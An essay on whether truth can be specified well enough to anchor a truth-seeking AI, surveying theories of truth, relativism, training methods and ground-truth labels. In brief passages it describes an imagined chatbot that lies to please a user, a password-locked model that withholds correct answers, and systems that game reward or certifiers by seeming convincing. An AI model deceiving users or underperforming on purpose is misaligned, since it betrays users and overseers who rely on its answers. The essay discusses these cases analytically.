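# Can truth be specified objectively enough to anchor a truth-seeking AI?

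## What is a truth-seeking AI, and what would it take to anchor one?

A truth-seeking AI is a system that uses evidence and reasoning to bring its beliefs closer to how things actually are. "Belief" is shorthand for a claim that the system's answers rely on, whether the claim is in its numerical parameters or in the text it produces while working on a problem. The best-known call for such a system came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, in an April 2023 television interview. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reported that he promised a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". His reason was safety. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk is working on a ‘truth-seeking’ rival to ChatGPT* (2023) quoted him as saying that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would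 be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are "an interesting part of the universe".

Musk repeated the idea that July, when he launched xAI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He later made a stronger claim, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*: "Rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI." xAI's chatbot Grok carries the slogan "The truth-seeking AI assistant" on its landing page. Finke and Casper (2026) quote the slogan at the start of *Corporate Loyalty*, a study of how AI systems treat their makers' controversies. A truth-seeking system would not necessarily be safe, since it could learn a great deal about people without caring what happens to them.

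A common reply to Musk is that nobody can say what truth is, so a developer who promises to seek it has promised nothing definite. Bailey and Schneider (2023), in *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True*, came close to this objection when they wrote that Musk should first have asked what it means for us to know that something is true. Their main objections, though, were that nobody can inspect how a chatbot arrives at its answers, and that a chatbot the public takes for the voice of reason becomes an arbiter. A reader commenting on Marcus's post raised a more technical version of the common reply, asking how a language model, which learns which words tend to follow which, could tell whether it was adhering to the truth. Users also mean different things by truth. It is the most common thing people ask of AI, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), but some of them mean that the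 system should present all sides and let them judge, while a smaller group means science, peer review or fact-checking.

### Honesty, truthfulness and truth-seeking

Part of the dispute comes from confusing seeking truth with telling it. Honesty is saying what one believes, whether or not it is true, while truthfulness is saying what is true, or at least avoiding false statements. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a mathematical paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, defines truthfulness exactly. If a question concerns a variable Y and the agent answers y, the answer is truthful if and only if Y = y. This condition does not refer to the agent's state of mind. The paper's definition of honesty requires both a model of the world and a model of the world as the agent represents it, so an honest answer will be false wherever that representation is wrong.

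Truth-seeking concerns how an AI forms its beliefs. The LessWrong post *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* illustrates this with three replies from an imaginary chatbot. The post is part of the series *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, which grew out of a fellowship project at Anthropic. In 1543, a user asks the chatbot, LatGPT, which was trained largely on church text, whether Copernicus is right in his new book that the Earth goes round the Sun. In the dishonest reply, LatGPT privately reasons that heliocentrism is probably correct but that the user is a clergyman who may get angry, so it answers "false". In the reply that is honest but not truth-seeking, LatGPT also answers "false", but believes it, because heliocentrism contradicts the Pope. In the truth-seeking reply, LatGPT ranks astronomical observation above the Pope as a source, finds that heliocentrism explains past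 data better, and answers that it might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

The example is invented, and it simplifies the history. Copernicus dedicated his book to Pope Paul III, the Church suspended it only in 1616, and its predictions of planetary positions were not clearly better than those of the old Earth-centred tables. There was also good evidence against a moving Earth. If the Earth moved, the stars should appear to shift position over the year, and astronomers did not detect such a shift until the 1830s. A system that weighed the evidence available in 1543 and concluded that the Earth stands still would have been wrong, even though it was honest and truth-seeking.

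None of the three replies illustrates truthfulness, but a hypothetical one can. Suppose LatGPT has learned from its church texts that the Sun goes round the Earth but, to please an astronomer, tells him that the Earth goes round the Sun. That answer is truthful but dishonest. Anthropic has produced the converse case, in which a system gives a wrong answer although the right one is available to it, by fine-tuning a Claude model to answer mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a certain password.

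Developers do not always distinguish truth-seeking from honesty. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, in a passage reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), describes honesty as partly "the practice of continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself", which makes truth-seeking part of honesty. There is a case for this, because a speaker who deliberately avoids the evidence can sincerely say almost anything. But the two need separate names when deciding what to test. A check on honesty compares what a system says with what it believes, so the churchman's LatGPT could get a perfect score without changing at all.

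### Defining truth and testing for it

The LessWrong post defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge, through reasoning, the beliefs stored in its own parameters. This definition doesn't specify when the model should do so, and a system that reopened every question every time would make no progress. One could add that the changes must bring the beliefs closer to the truth, but that requires a definition of truth. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* mentions several candidates: predictive power over future observations, alignment with some fundamental reality, and being falsifiable but not yet falsified. It adds that all of them are hard to put into practice in machine learning outside fields such as mathematics.

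The candidates answer different questions, so they don't compete. "Alignment with reality" is a definition of what it is for a claim to be true. Predictive power is better understood as a criterion of truth, a fallible test of whether a claim is true. Similarly, one standard definition of an acid is a substance that gives up protons, while a common test for an acid is whether it turns litmus paper red. Turning litmus red isn't what makes something an acid, and the test can fail, as when damp chlorine gas bleaches the paper. Litmus is still useful, and people used it long before chemists had the definition.

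Philosophers disagree about how to define truth. According to the correspondence theory, a claim is true when it matches how things are. This fits ordinary speech, but it is hard to explain what matching means for claims such as "there are no unicorns" or "there are infinitely many prime numbers". According to the coherence theory, a claim is true because it belongs to a system of beliefs that fit together and support one another. More than one system might meet that description, so the theory's defenders have to say which one they mean.

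Pragmatists tie truth to inquiry and its uses. Charles Sanders Peirce identified it with the opinion investigators would settle on if they inquired far enough, and William James with what proves itself good to believe. Deflationists think there is little to define. They hold that calling the sentence "snow is white" true is just saying that snow is white, and that the word "true" is useful mainly because it lets speakers endorse claims without repeating them, as in "everything the witness said is true".

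In 1933 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski set out a schema that people on most sides of this argument can accept:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

Other sentences follow the same pattern, with the sentence in quotation marks on the left and without them on the right. Tarski held that an adequate definition of truth for a language must yield every sentence of this form. He had to restrict the languages to which this applies, because a language that can describe its own sentences as true or false allows "this sentence is false", which would be true if and only if it were false. He therefore defined truth for one language from within a richer one. He also held that people can accept the schema without committing to a particular theory of knowledge, which makes it widely acceptable but of little help to somebody who wants to find something out.

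By the schema, the sentence "It rained on the site of Paris exactly ten thousand years ago today" is true if and only if it rained there on that day. The condition is clear, but no trace survives that would let anyone check whether it was met. Likewise, the formula Y = y above defines a truthful answer but gives no way to learn the value of Y. Two people can therefore agree completely about what truth is and still have no way to test whether a claim is true. People can also check claims without any theory of truth, as an accountant does when finding an error in a ledger.

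Much of the disagreement over truth in AI is about how to test for it. The users who asked for peer-reviewed or fact-checked answers were naming procedures they trust. Those who wanted all sides are harder to classify. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* allows that some of them may doubt there is a single truth, while others may only suspect that interested parties are pushing their own version. Bailey and Schneider also focus on procedure, saying that a solid justification requires a transparent process. This is probably too strong as a general rule. A cook can check an oven thermometer against another one without knowing how either works, and developers can check an opaque model against outcomes in the same way, if they have the outcomes.

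So the lack of an agreed definition does not by itself leave an AI with nothing to seek. Its developers need an anchor, meaning a standard outside the system's own opinion by which its claims are corrected in training or in use. Only a criterion can serve as that standard. But *truthfulness standards and credibility*, a contribution to the Alignment Forum, a site for AI-safety research, argues that "we can't measure truthfulness, only credibility". A standard meant to require truthfulness will in fact require whatever satisfies the people who certify it, and the easiest way to meet it may be to become more convincing. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Any anchor is open to this problem, but a panel of judges is far more vulnerable than a thermometer because judges can be persuaded.

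### How developers make a language model

Language models learn from an enormous record of what people have found out, but that record does not serve as an anchor. The way developers build these systems shows why.

The first stage, pretraining, consists of predicting text. Developers collect a very large body of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes the way such a model produces text as

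$$\hat{x}_{t+1} \sim \hat{P}_D(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$$

which says that the model draws the next token from its own estimate of how text in the training data D continues after the tokens from 1 to t. Statisticians call the method maximum likelihood, because it looks for the parameters that make the observed text as probable as possible.

After pretraining, a model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces its own answers, these are scored, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The score may come from people's preferences between answers, a model that imitates those preferences, or a mechanical check such as whether a program passes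 its tests.

Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Meta, argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. It is not sufficient because a lie repeated a million times in the training text becomes highly probable but is still false. LatGPT is an example, since in a library of church writing the likely continuation of "the Earth" is that it stands still. Likelihood is not necessary because improbable things happen every day, such as winning the lottery or being diagnosed with a rare disease. A model that favours the likely continuation will tend towards the generic one instead.

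The point about repeated falsehoods is the stronger of the two. When people often repeat a lie, a model can estimate perfectly what people write and still mislead. A model that gives a lottery ticket one chance in ten million has the odds right, and it goes wrong only if it treats "improbable" as "false" or ignores a report that the ticket won.

A model can also predict well on familiar material without having learned the underlying rule. Lopez-Paz gives the example of a network that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly but may fail on four digits, because nothing in its training required it to learn how carrying works. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and it barely separates right from wrong when the probabilities are close to even. On a question with two possible answers, a model that gives the right one 51% gets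 the question right with a loss of 0.67, and a model that gives it 49% gets the question wrong with a loss of 0.71. A model that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6, although it picks the same wrong answer as the model at 49%. This scoring rewards accurate probabilities when somebody has checked the outcomes, but in pretraining the "right answer" is whatever the writer happened to put next.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* takes a different view. It asserts that pretraining and reinforcement learning on reasoning both "target truth", while fine-tuning on instructions targets preference. The claim has some merit, because a model that has to predict the last line of a physics solution does better if its parameters capture some physics. But the post's evidence is a correlation with scores on LMArena, a leaderboard built from users' votes between answers, and those votes measure what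 people like. It seems safer to say that pretraining picks up both the truths and the errors in its training text, and provides no separate way to tell them apart.

### Where an anchor could act

An external standard can enter at three points in the life of such a system. One is the training signal. If the reward in reinforcement learning comes from a proof checker or the recorded outcome of an event, training moves the parameters towards answers that are right by that standard, including any errors in it. This trains truthfulness directly but honesty only indirectly. Developers cannot read a system's beliefs off its parameters, so, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains, a natural proposal is to reward true answers and hope that honest agents result. But a system with a false belief gets more reward under this scheme if it gives a true answer it does not believe.

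Ground truth can also be used in evaluation. Developers put questions to a finished model, score its answers against labels or outcomes they take to be correct, and use the result to decide whether to release the model or keep working on it. The scoring doesn't change the model, and the score's value depends on its independence from training, which is easy to lose. TruthSeekingGym, the software that *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* introduces as a companion to the LessWrong post, measures, among other things, whether a model reaches correct conclusions and whether its reasoning gets worse when the user voices an opinion. It can then train models on the same signals. This is convenient for research, but a high score after such training is weaker evidence of truth-seeking than the same score before it.

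The remaining place to anchor a system is in use, while it is answering a question. It can run the code it has written, open the source it is about to cite, or look for evidence against its draft answer. Lopez-Paz sketches a check of this sort, which tests whether a claim stays the same when the circumstances around it change. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) lists verification, cross-referencing and the search for disconfirming evidence among the habits of a truth-seeking agent, and states that current agents do not explicitly aim for them. It adds that agents generally cannot correct their own errors without outside feedback, but it bases this on work from 2023, which is old for this field. Even a system that was good at reviewing its own answers would not be anchored by doing so, because it would still be judging them by its own opinion. An outside check, however,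 corrects only one claim at a time and leaves the parameters unchanged unless developers feed the result back into training, so the same mistake can return in the next conversation.

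## Is truth subjective?

An outside check can correct a claim only if the claim is right or wrong independently of whoever makes it. People who call truth subjective deny that claims have this independence, but they may mean different things. Some mean that every truth holds only for the person or culture that believes it. Others mean only that certain subjects, such as taste in food, have no objective truths. Many point out that people disagree and that nobody is neutral enough to judge between them. Critics of AI often mean that the people who make the labels used to train and score AI systems bring their own theories and interests to the work. Only the claim that every truth is relative would leave an AI with nothing to seek, and it is the hardest of the four to defend.

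### Truth relative to a believer

Relativism about truth is the view that a claim is true only relative to a person, culture or standpoint. Protagoras, a Greek teacher of the fifth century BCE, opened his book *Truth* with the words "Of all things the measure is man". The book is lost, and the main source for what he meant is Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, which gives the example of a wind that feels cold to one person and not to another. On Protagoras's view, the wind is cold for the first person and not for the second, and there is nothing more to find out about whether it is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020) argues that he meant his claim to cover opinions of every kind, including judgements of right and wrong.

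Plato has Socrates reply that the thesis refutes itself. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, sets out the argument as it looks on a first reading:

1. Every judgement is true.
2. Somebody judges that statement 1 is false.
3. So it is true that statement 1 is false.
4. So statement 1 is false.

The argument is valid, and Socrates himself is enough to make statement 2 correct. Nobody can consistently hold, then, that every judgement is simply true. But Protagoras held that each judgement is true *for* the person who makes it, and with those words restored the argument comes out differently:

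1. A claim is true for a person if and only if that person believes it.
2. Socrates believes that statement 1 is false.
3. So statement 1 is false for Socrates.

It doesn't follow that statement 1 is false for Protagoras, who can go on believing it. Plato includes the words "for him" when he reports the thesis but drops them when he attacks it, which the classicist Gregory Vlastos attributed to carelessness. Erginel thinks Plato's argument works even with those words restored, if we ask whether the thesis applies to itself.

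If relativism does not apply to itself, it is an objective truth while all others are relative. But it then implies many more objective truths. If it is objectively true that the wind is cold for Socrates exactly when he believes it is, the same holds for Theaetetus, and for every other person and every other claim. These are all true whatever anyone believes about them. Socrates rejects relativism, which makes it false for him even though it is objectively true. "False for Socrates" then seems to mean only that he doesn't believe it.

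Suppose instead that the thesis does apply to itself. Relativists usually reply that relativism is then true for them and false for everybody else. The obvious weakness of this reply is that it gives non-relativists no reason to become relativists. Erginel argues that it also fails on its own terms. To accept it, we have to picture each person in a private world where that person's beliefs are true, and then treat relativism and its denial as equals, each true in the worlds of those who accept it. But in this picture, Erginel writes, "some of those worlds belong to fools who think there are no private worlds", so anyone who accepts the picture has already accepted relativism.

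This shows that the comparison is not neutral, but it less clearly refutes a stubborn relativist. She could answer that the picture, too, is true only for her, and say the same about whatever comes next. She can avoid contradicting herself this way, but nobody else has to consider anything she claims. Erginel partly concedes this, saying that Protagoras can avoid admitting defeat, though only by giving up a great deal.

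Relativists must also explain what "true for" adds to "believed by". The philosopher Harvey Siegel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, finds "true for me" easier to understand as a report of what I believe than as a special kind of truth. If that is all it means, relativism is only the claim that people believe what they believe. The encyclopedia also considers a more demanding version, in which a claim is true for a person if she would believe it after reasoning well, by her own standards, with all the relevant information. This version allows people to be wrong. Someone who adds up a bill incorrectly would change her mind on checking it, so her total is false even for her. An AI could seek truth of this sort, and others could correct its mistakes. But the relevant information must itself be true to be of any help, and the relativist must then explain for whom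 it is true.

The *Theaetetus* also contains an argument that does not depend on applying the thesis to itself, which Keeling (2020), in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, calls the Future Argument. A patient expects to have a fever tomorrow, and his doctor expects that he will not. Both forecasts are about how the patient will feel, and Protagoras holds that the patient is the measure of that. If the patient feels well the next day, his forecast was wrong by his own experience. Protagoras could reply that the forecast was true for the patient when he made it, but then no forecast could be mistaken when it was made, and there would be no point in asking a doctor. So even someone who accepts that each person is the final authority on their present sensations has a reason to distinguish better predictions from worse ones.

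Relativists are right that some statements leave something out. "The wind is cold" may be short for "the wind feels cold to me", so two people who say opposite things about the wind may both be right about how it feels to them. But if the wind feels cold to Socrates, that is a fact about Socrates, and it is just as true for Protagoras.

### Taste and boiling points

A person can hold that some subjects have no objective truths without refuting themselves, because the view need not apply to itself. For example, the claim that taste is relative can be objectively true because it is not itself a matter of taste.

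The usual argument for relativism about a subject starts from what philosophers call faultless disagreement. Ann says pretzels are tasty and Ben says they are not. They seem to contradict each other, but it is hard to see what either has got wrong, because nobody could tell Ben where to look for a fact about the tastiness of pretzels that he had missed.

One explanation, contextualism, is that "tasty" means "tasty to me". Ann and Ben are then both right, but they don't disagree, just as they wouldn't if Ann said "I'm hungry" and Ben said "I'm not". The philosopher John MacFarlane has a more ambitious explanation that tries to keep the disagreement. On his view, Ann and Ben are talking about the same claim, and its truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. "Pretzels are tasty" is true and Ben is wrong when assessed by Ann's tastes, and the reverse holds when it is assessed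 by Ben's. If Carla overhears them, she assesses what both have said by her own tastes, regardless of who is speaking. If Ann has gone off pretzels ten years later, she can assess her old claim by her new tastes, call it false and take it back. A summary on PhilArchive lists retractions of this kind among the intuitions that philosophers offer in favour of such theories.

Critics object that if both sides can be right, they hardly disagree. The philosopher Gareth Evans had earlier asked what speakers should aim at if the correctness of their words can change after they have spoken. MacFarlane answers, roughly, that people should say what is true by their own standards at the time, and be ready to withdraw it if it is false by the standards that apply when somebody challenges it. People do seem to talk about food and films this way, but it is harder to tell from how they talk whether they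 are disagreeing about a single claim or just pressing their preferences on one another.

For the question of whether truth is subjective, the scope of MacFarlane's relativism matters more than whether he is right. His relativism is a theory about particular English words, which according to PhilArchive include "tasty", "knows", "tomorrow" and "might". The idea is quite natural for "might". Ann, who has not looked outside, says that it might be raining, and Ben, who is at the window, says that it can't be. Whether it "might" be raining depends on who has what information, but whether it is raining does not. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* describes MacFarlane's view that the truth of a sentence about what somebody knows can depend on standards of knowledge. A strict assessor and a lenient one might therefore disagree over whether Galileo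 knew that the Earth moves, while agreeing that it does move.

Now suppose Ann says that water boils at 100°C and Ben says that it boils at 95°C. They may both be right, if Ann lives by the sea and Ben lives in Denver, where the air pressure is lower. As in contextualism about taste, the contradiction disappears when each of them adds the missing context. But if they are looking at the same pan, at least one of them is wrong, and Carla can find out who with a thermometer. Ann's preferences and upbringing won't change the reading. No instrument can settle their disagreement about pretzels in this way. A laboratory could measure the salt, but Ben can accept the result and still not like the pretzels. Faultless disagreement is possible about taste because people can agree on every measurement and still differ, which Ann and Ben cannot do about the pan.

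Even where taste is relative, there are related objective facts, such as whether Ben likes pretzels and how many people in Denver buy them. A system that recommends food can be right or wrong about both. If someone asks it whether pretzels are tasty, it can answer truthfully that many people think so.

### Disagreement without a judge

Another argument that truth is subjective starts from disputes that nobody seems able to settle. Informed, honest and intelligent people disagree, each side judges the evidence by its own standards, and there is no neutral standard for choosing between them. Some relativists conclude that each side is right from its own point of view.

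Disagreement about a question does not make its answer subjective, as the dispute over the age of the Earth illustrates. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that its crust had solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago, and he later favoured the low end of that range. Many geologists thought that rocks and fossils needed far more time. Competent people argued for decades, using different methods that gave different answers. In 1956 the geochemist Clair Patterson used the proportions of different forms of lead in meteorites to put the Earth's age at 4.55 billion years. The Earth's age had never depended on whether the parties agreed, and even Kelvin's upper limit was too low by a factor of more than ten.

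Some disputes will never end this way, but one side can still be right, as with the rain in Paris ten thousand years ago. If there were no fact wherever people disagree, there would be no fact about whether that principle is true, because people disagree about it too.

The claim that no neutral standard exists is partly right, because justification has to begin somewhere, and a person who defends all her standards at once will have to use some of them in the defence. The philosopher Steven Hales, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, concludes that relativism is the best way to avoid scepticism. But people whose standards differ usually share many of them. Philosophers often use Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine as an example of incompatible ideas of evidence, with Galileo relying on the telescope and Bellarmine on Scripture. Bellarmine, however, wrote in 1615 that if somebody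 truly demonstrated that the Earth goes round the Sun, the Church would have to reconsider its reading of the passages that seemed to contradict it. He doubted that such a demonstration existed. So the two men agreed that a demonstration would count, and further evidence could help to resolve their disagreement about whether anyone had produced one.

Relativism is also a poor explanation of why people argue. The encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Jussi Suikkanen about utilitarians and followers of Kant who dispute whether it is right to push one man off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. Both sides already accept that pushing him is right by utilitarian principles and wrong by Kantian ones. If moral truth were only relative to a set of principles, they would have nothing left to argue about, yet they go on arguing. So a long-running dispute is not automatically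 evidence for relativism. It doesn't prove that there is a moral fact to find either, since both sides could be mistaken about what they are doing.

Many people outside philosophy favour relativism because it seems tolerant. They reasonably fear that someone who claims to have the truth will force it on others, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users makes that fear more pressing. But relativism offers little protection, because it implies that tolerance is good only for those who already value it. Admitting that one could be wrong offers more protection, and a person can be wrong only if the truth doesn't depend on what they believe.

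Disagreement is still evidence. If two equally careful doctors read the same scan differently, a third person should be less confident in either reading and look for a better test. An AI trained on only one doctor's opinions will pick up that doctor's mistakes.

### Labels made by people

The better test will also involve human choices. Scientists decide what to observe, which instruments to use and how to describe what they find, and these choices depend on what they already believe. Even Karl Popper, a firm opponent of relativism, accepted that theory influences observation. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn went further, writing that one might wish to say that, after Copernicus, astronomers "lived in a different world".

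An observation can depend heavily on a theory and still help to correct it. John Flamsteed recorded Uranus in 1690 and catalogued it as a star. William Herschel noticed its disc in 1781 and took it for a comet. Both men relied on their existing ideas to interpret what they saw, and both were wrong. But Flamsteed had also written down the object's position, and once astronomers realised it was a planet, they used his observation to help work out its orbit. His assumptions had affected how he classified the object but not the position he recorded.

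The same issue arises in machine learning over ground truth. A developer who wants a model to recognise pneumonia collects chest X-rays that doctors have labelled as showing it or not, and counts how often the model agrees with those labels. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argue in *Truth Machines* that these labels look like neutral facts but result from choices about how to describe the world, what problem to solve and what counts as a solution. They quote the researcher Kate Crawford, who writes that a system's designer has the power "to decide what the truth of the world will be".

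Munn and colleagues' main case is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI employed 40 English-speaking workers to choose the best of several responses to each prompt, told them to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and then trained the model on their choices. The workers often disagreed, which Munn and colleagues attribute partly to tiredness and partly to differences in background. They add that OpenAI wrote the instructions and chose whose opinions to collect. They conclude that the model's "truth" is a mixture of what is common in its training text, what is internally consistent, what matches reality and what people find useful.

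Much of this is right about how these systems are built, and developers who speak of ground truth often forget it. But it does not follow that the designer decides what is true. Munn and colleagues themselves mention AI models that did well against their labels and then failed in real hospitals, because the labels left out much of what doctors know from practice. If labels determined what is true, a model that matched them could not have failed. A doctor can mark an X-ray as clear when the patient has pneumonia. The label does not change the infection, so a laboratory test or the patient's next few days may show the mistake.

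A judgement sometimes creates the fact it describes. When a jury returns a guilty verdict, the defendant is convicted, and no later evidence could show that the jury had not convicted him, though it could show that he did not commit the crime. Similarly, an InstructGPT label was almost certainly right about which response a worker preferred, but it could easily be wrong about which response was true. Training on these labels taught the model what workers preferred at least as much as what was true.

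In a small experiment, Munn and colleagues also gave several sizes of GPT-3 and InstructGPT the words "Two plus two equals" 100 times each and recorded the next word. Some larger models answered wrongly up to a quarter of the time. They connect this with George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which the Party can require people to believe that two and two make five. Training on human feedback removed the error in all but one of the models, and ChatGPT never made it. But when they asked ChatGPT what the Party in the novel would announce, it correctly answered "five". They take the results to show that different models construct different arrangements for truth. A simpler explanation is that the prompt was ambiguous. Continuing a text and doing a sum are different tasks with different correct answers, and specifying the task removes the apparent conflict about addition.

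The authors acknowledge that an extreme view of truth as socially made can lead people to deny any claim they like, as conspiracy theorists do. They recommend combining it with the view that people can test claims against some kind of reality, even if they understand that reality imperfectly. Without that addition, the extreme view has strange consequences. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher and critic of relativism, has pointed out that if scientific facts came into existence when scientists agreed on them, a twentieth-century consensus would have caused dinosaurs to have the anatomy they had.

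Another reason to be careful with labels is that people don't all mean the same thing when they call a statement true. *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, a short 2026 review by Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, divides everyday judgements of truth into three questions: whether a statement could be true at all, whether it is true, and whether to assert it. Psychologists have found that two considerations affect how people answer the first question. One is whether the subject seems objective, like mathematics, or subjective, like food. People differ in particular over morality, which some treat as an expression of attitudes and others as closer to science. The other is whether anyone could find out the answer. For example, people may decide that a question about God is not a matter of truth because no observation could settle it.

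This may help explain why "truth is subjective" sounds so plausible. People easily confuse "nobody can check" with "there is no truth of the matter". The review mainly proposes research, and says there is no principled theory yet of how people make this judgement.

People can also agree on the facts but disagree about whether to call a statement true. In a 2023 study that Oktar and colleagues describe, participants who knew exactly how accurate a statement was reached opposite conclusions about whether it was true, depending on whether its source was trying to inform or to deceive. Oktar and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been reluctant to endorse a deceiver. If so, a developer who asks workers to mark statements as "true" will get a mixture of judgements about accuracy and about the speaker. The developer would do better to ask, for example, whether a figure matches the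 official statistics, and to ask about the speaker's motives separately.

### Objectivity as invariance

If the infection is there regardless of the label, its presence is an objective fact. The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to explain what this means in his 2001 book *Invariances*, which Lopez-Paz quotes at length. Nozick starts with three marks of an objective fact: people can access it from different angles, such as by both seeing and feeling that a coin is round; different observers can come to agree about it; and it holds independently of what anyone believes, hopes or observes.

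He then argues that a single feature, invariance, explains all three. Something is invariant if it stays the same when something else changes. If the coin's shape stays the same when the observer moves, uses a different sense or is replaced by someone else, that explains why the shape can be detected in several ways, why observers agree about it and why their opinions don't affect it. Nozick defines an objective fact as one that is invariant under all "admissible" transformations, meaning all the changes that ought to make no difference.

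Agreement by itself is a much weaker sign. On a hot day, everyone on a road may see what looks like water ahead, and a camera will record it too, but the appearance vanishes as they walk towards it. Nozick's account explains why walking towards it matters more than adding another observer in the same place.

The best-known example of the account comes from Einstein's special theory of relativity, which people often cite in support of relativism. If a spaceship passes a space station at 60% of the speed of light, the crew might measure the ship as 100 metres long while observers on the station measure it as 80 metres, and both would be correct. Length depends on how the observer is moving relative to the object, and the time between two events also depends on the observer's motion.

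The theory also identifies something that does not vary. Suppose that the people on the station record two flashes of light, 5 seconds apart in time and 3 light-seconds apart in space, a light-second being the distance that light travels in a second. The ship, at 60% of the speed of light, covers exactly 3 light-seconds in those 5 seconds, so it is beside each flash as it happens. To the crew, both flashes therefore happen in the same place, and their clock shows 4 seconds between them. The space-time interval *s* combines the two measurements. For events along a single line its square is

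$$s^2 = (ct)^2 - x^2$$

where *t* is the time between the events, *x* is the distance between them and *c* is the speed of light. A second ship, travelling at the same speed in the opposite direction, gets different figures again, but all three observers calculate the same interval:

| Observer | Time between flashes (seconds) | Distance between flashes (light-seconds) | Square of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
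| Station | 5 | 3 | 25 − 9 = 16 |
| Ship | 4 | 0 | 16 − 0 = 16 |
| Second ship | 8.5 | 7.5 | 72.25 − 56.25 = 16 |

On Nozick's account, the interval is objective and the separate time and distance are not. Length in relativity doesn't depend on anyone's mind, so Lopez-Paz's description of it as "subjective" is misleading. An unattended camera on the station would also record a ship 80 metres long. The crew can work out that it would, and "the ship measures 80 metres from the station" is true for them as well. In *Three Kinds of Relativism*, Boghossian distinguishes discovering that a property such as length involves a frame of reference, as physicists did, from discovering that judgements about length are only relatively true. Einstein did not think that his theory supported relativism about knowledge or ethics, since its laws are the same for every observer. According to one account that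 Lopez-Paz cites, he regretted the name and would have preferred "theory of invariants".

The account also helps with the worry that incompatible theories can fit the same evidence. For example, two versions of Newton's physics might differ only in whether the whole universe is standing still or drifting at a constant speed. No mechanical experiment could tell them apart, because adding the same constant motion to everything leaves every acceleration unchanged. Many physicists and philosophers conclude that there is no fact about the universe's absolute speed. If they are right, the two theories' apparent disagreement isn't about anything real, and they agree about relative speeds, which experiments can measure. In other cases, two theories fit today's evidence but make different predictions about something nobody has yet observed, so at most one of them can be right.

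The weak point in Nozick's definition is the word "admissible". If every change counted, the boiling point of water would not be objective, since it varies with pressure. But if people could choose which changes count, they could classify any opinion as objective. An astrologer might claim that a horoscope is invariant because every properly trained astrologer reads it the same way, and exclude everyone else as unqualified. Nozick accepts that invariance is an incomplete test until someone specifies the admissible changes, and that nobody can do this in advance. Scientists start with regularities that people notice naturally, build theories from them, and use the theories to find further changes that ought to make no difference, revising both as they go. The philosopher James Woodward suggests treating invariance as a matter of degree and always stating which changes a relationship holds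 under. For example, "Water boils at 100°C" remains true when the cook, pan or thermometer changes, but not when the altitude does.

This procedure is partly circular, because we use theories to help choose the tests that those theories then have to pass. But it has corrected serious mistakes. Before Einstein, physicists assumed that an object's length was the same for all observers, however fast they were moving. They gave up this assumption because they could not reconcile it with how light behaves. The astrologer's list of qualified observers cannot be corrected this way, because he dismisses anyone whose reading would count against him.

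## Does coherence lead to truth?

Agreement among like-minded astrologers is poor evidence, but people often rely on agreement between claims in everyday life. A detective believes a story more readily when its parts fit together, and looks again at an alibi when they don't. An AI could check its own beliefs in the same way without a laboratory or labeled data, so coherence would be a very easy test of truth to apply if it worked.

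Coherence is the degree to which a set of beliefs is free of contradiction and its members support one another. The coherence theory of truth defines truth partly in terms of coherence. According to Olsson (2003), in *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most modern philosophers who stress coherence instead accept the correspondence theory or take truth for granted, and hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. Many also hold that coherence is a criterion of truth, which is the claim that matters for an AI.

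### Three grades of coherence

A set of beliefs is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2024) gives the simplest violation, which is to believe both that Paris is in France and that it is not. Other contradictions appear only when somebody looks at several beliefs at once. Suppose a teacher believes that Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Carla, and Carla is taller than Ann. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. The teacher can work out that at least one is false without measuring anybody, but would need to measure the children to find out which.

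Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 to 1. A set of credences is probabilistically coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 1, so a forecaster who gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain has incoherent credences.

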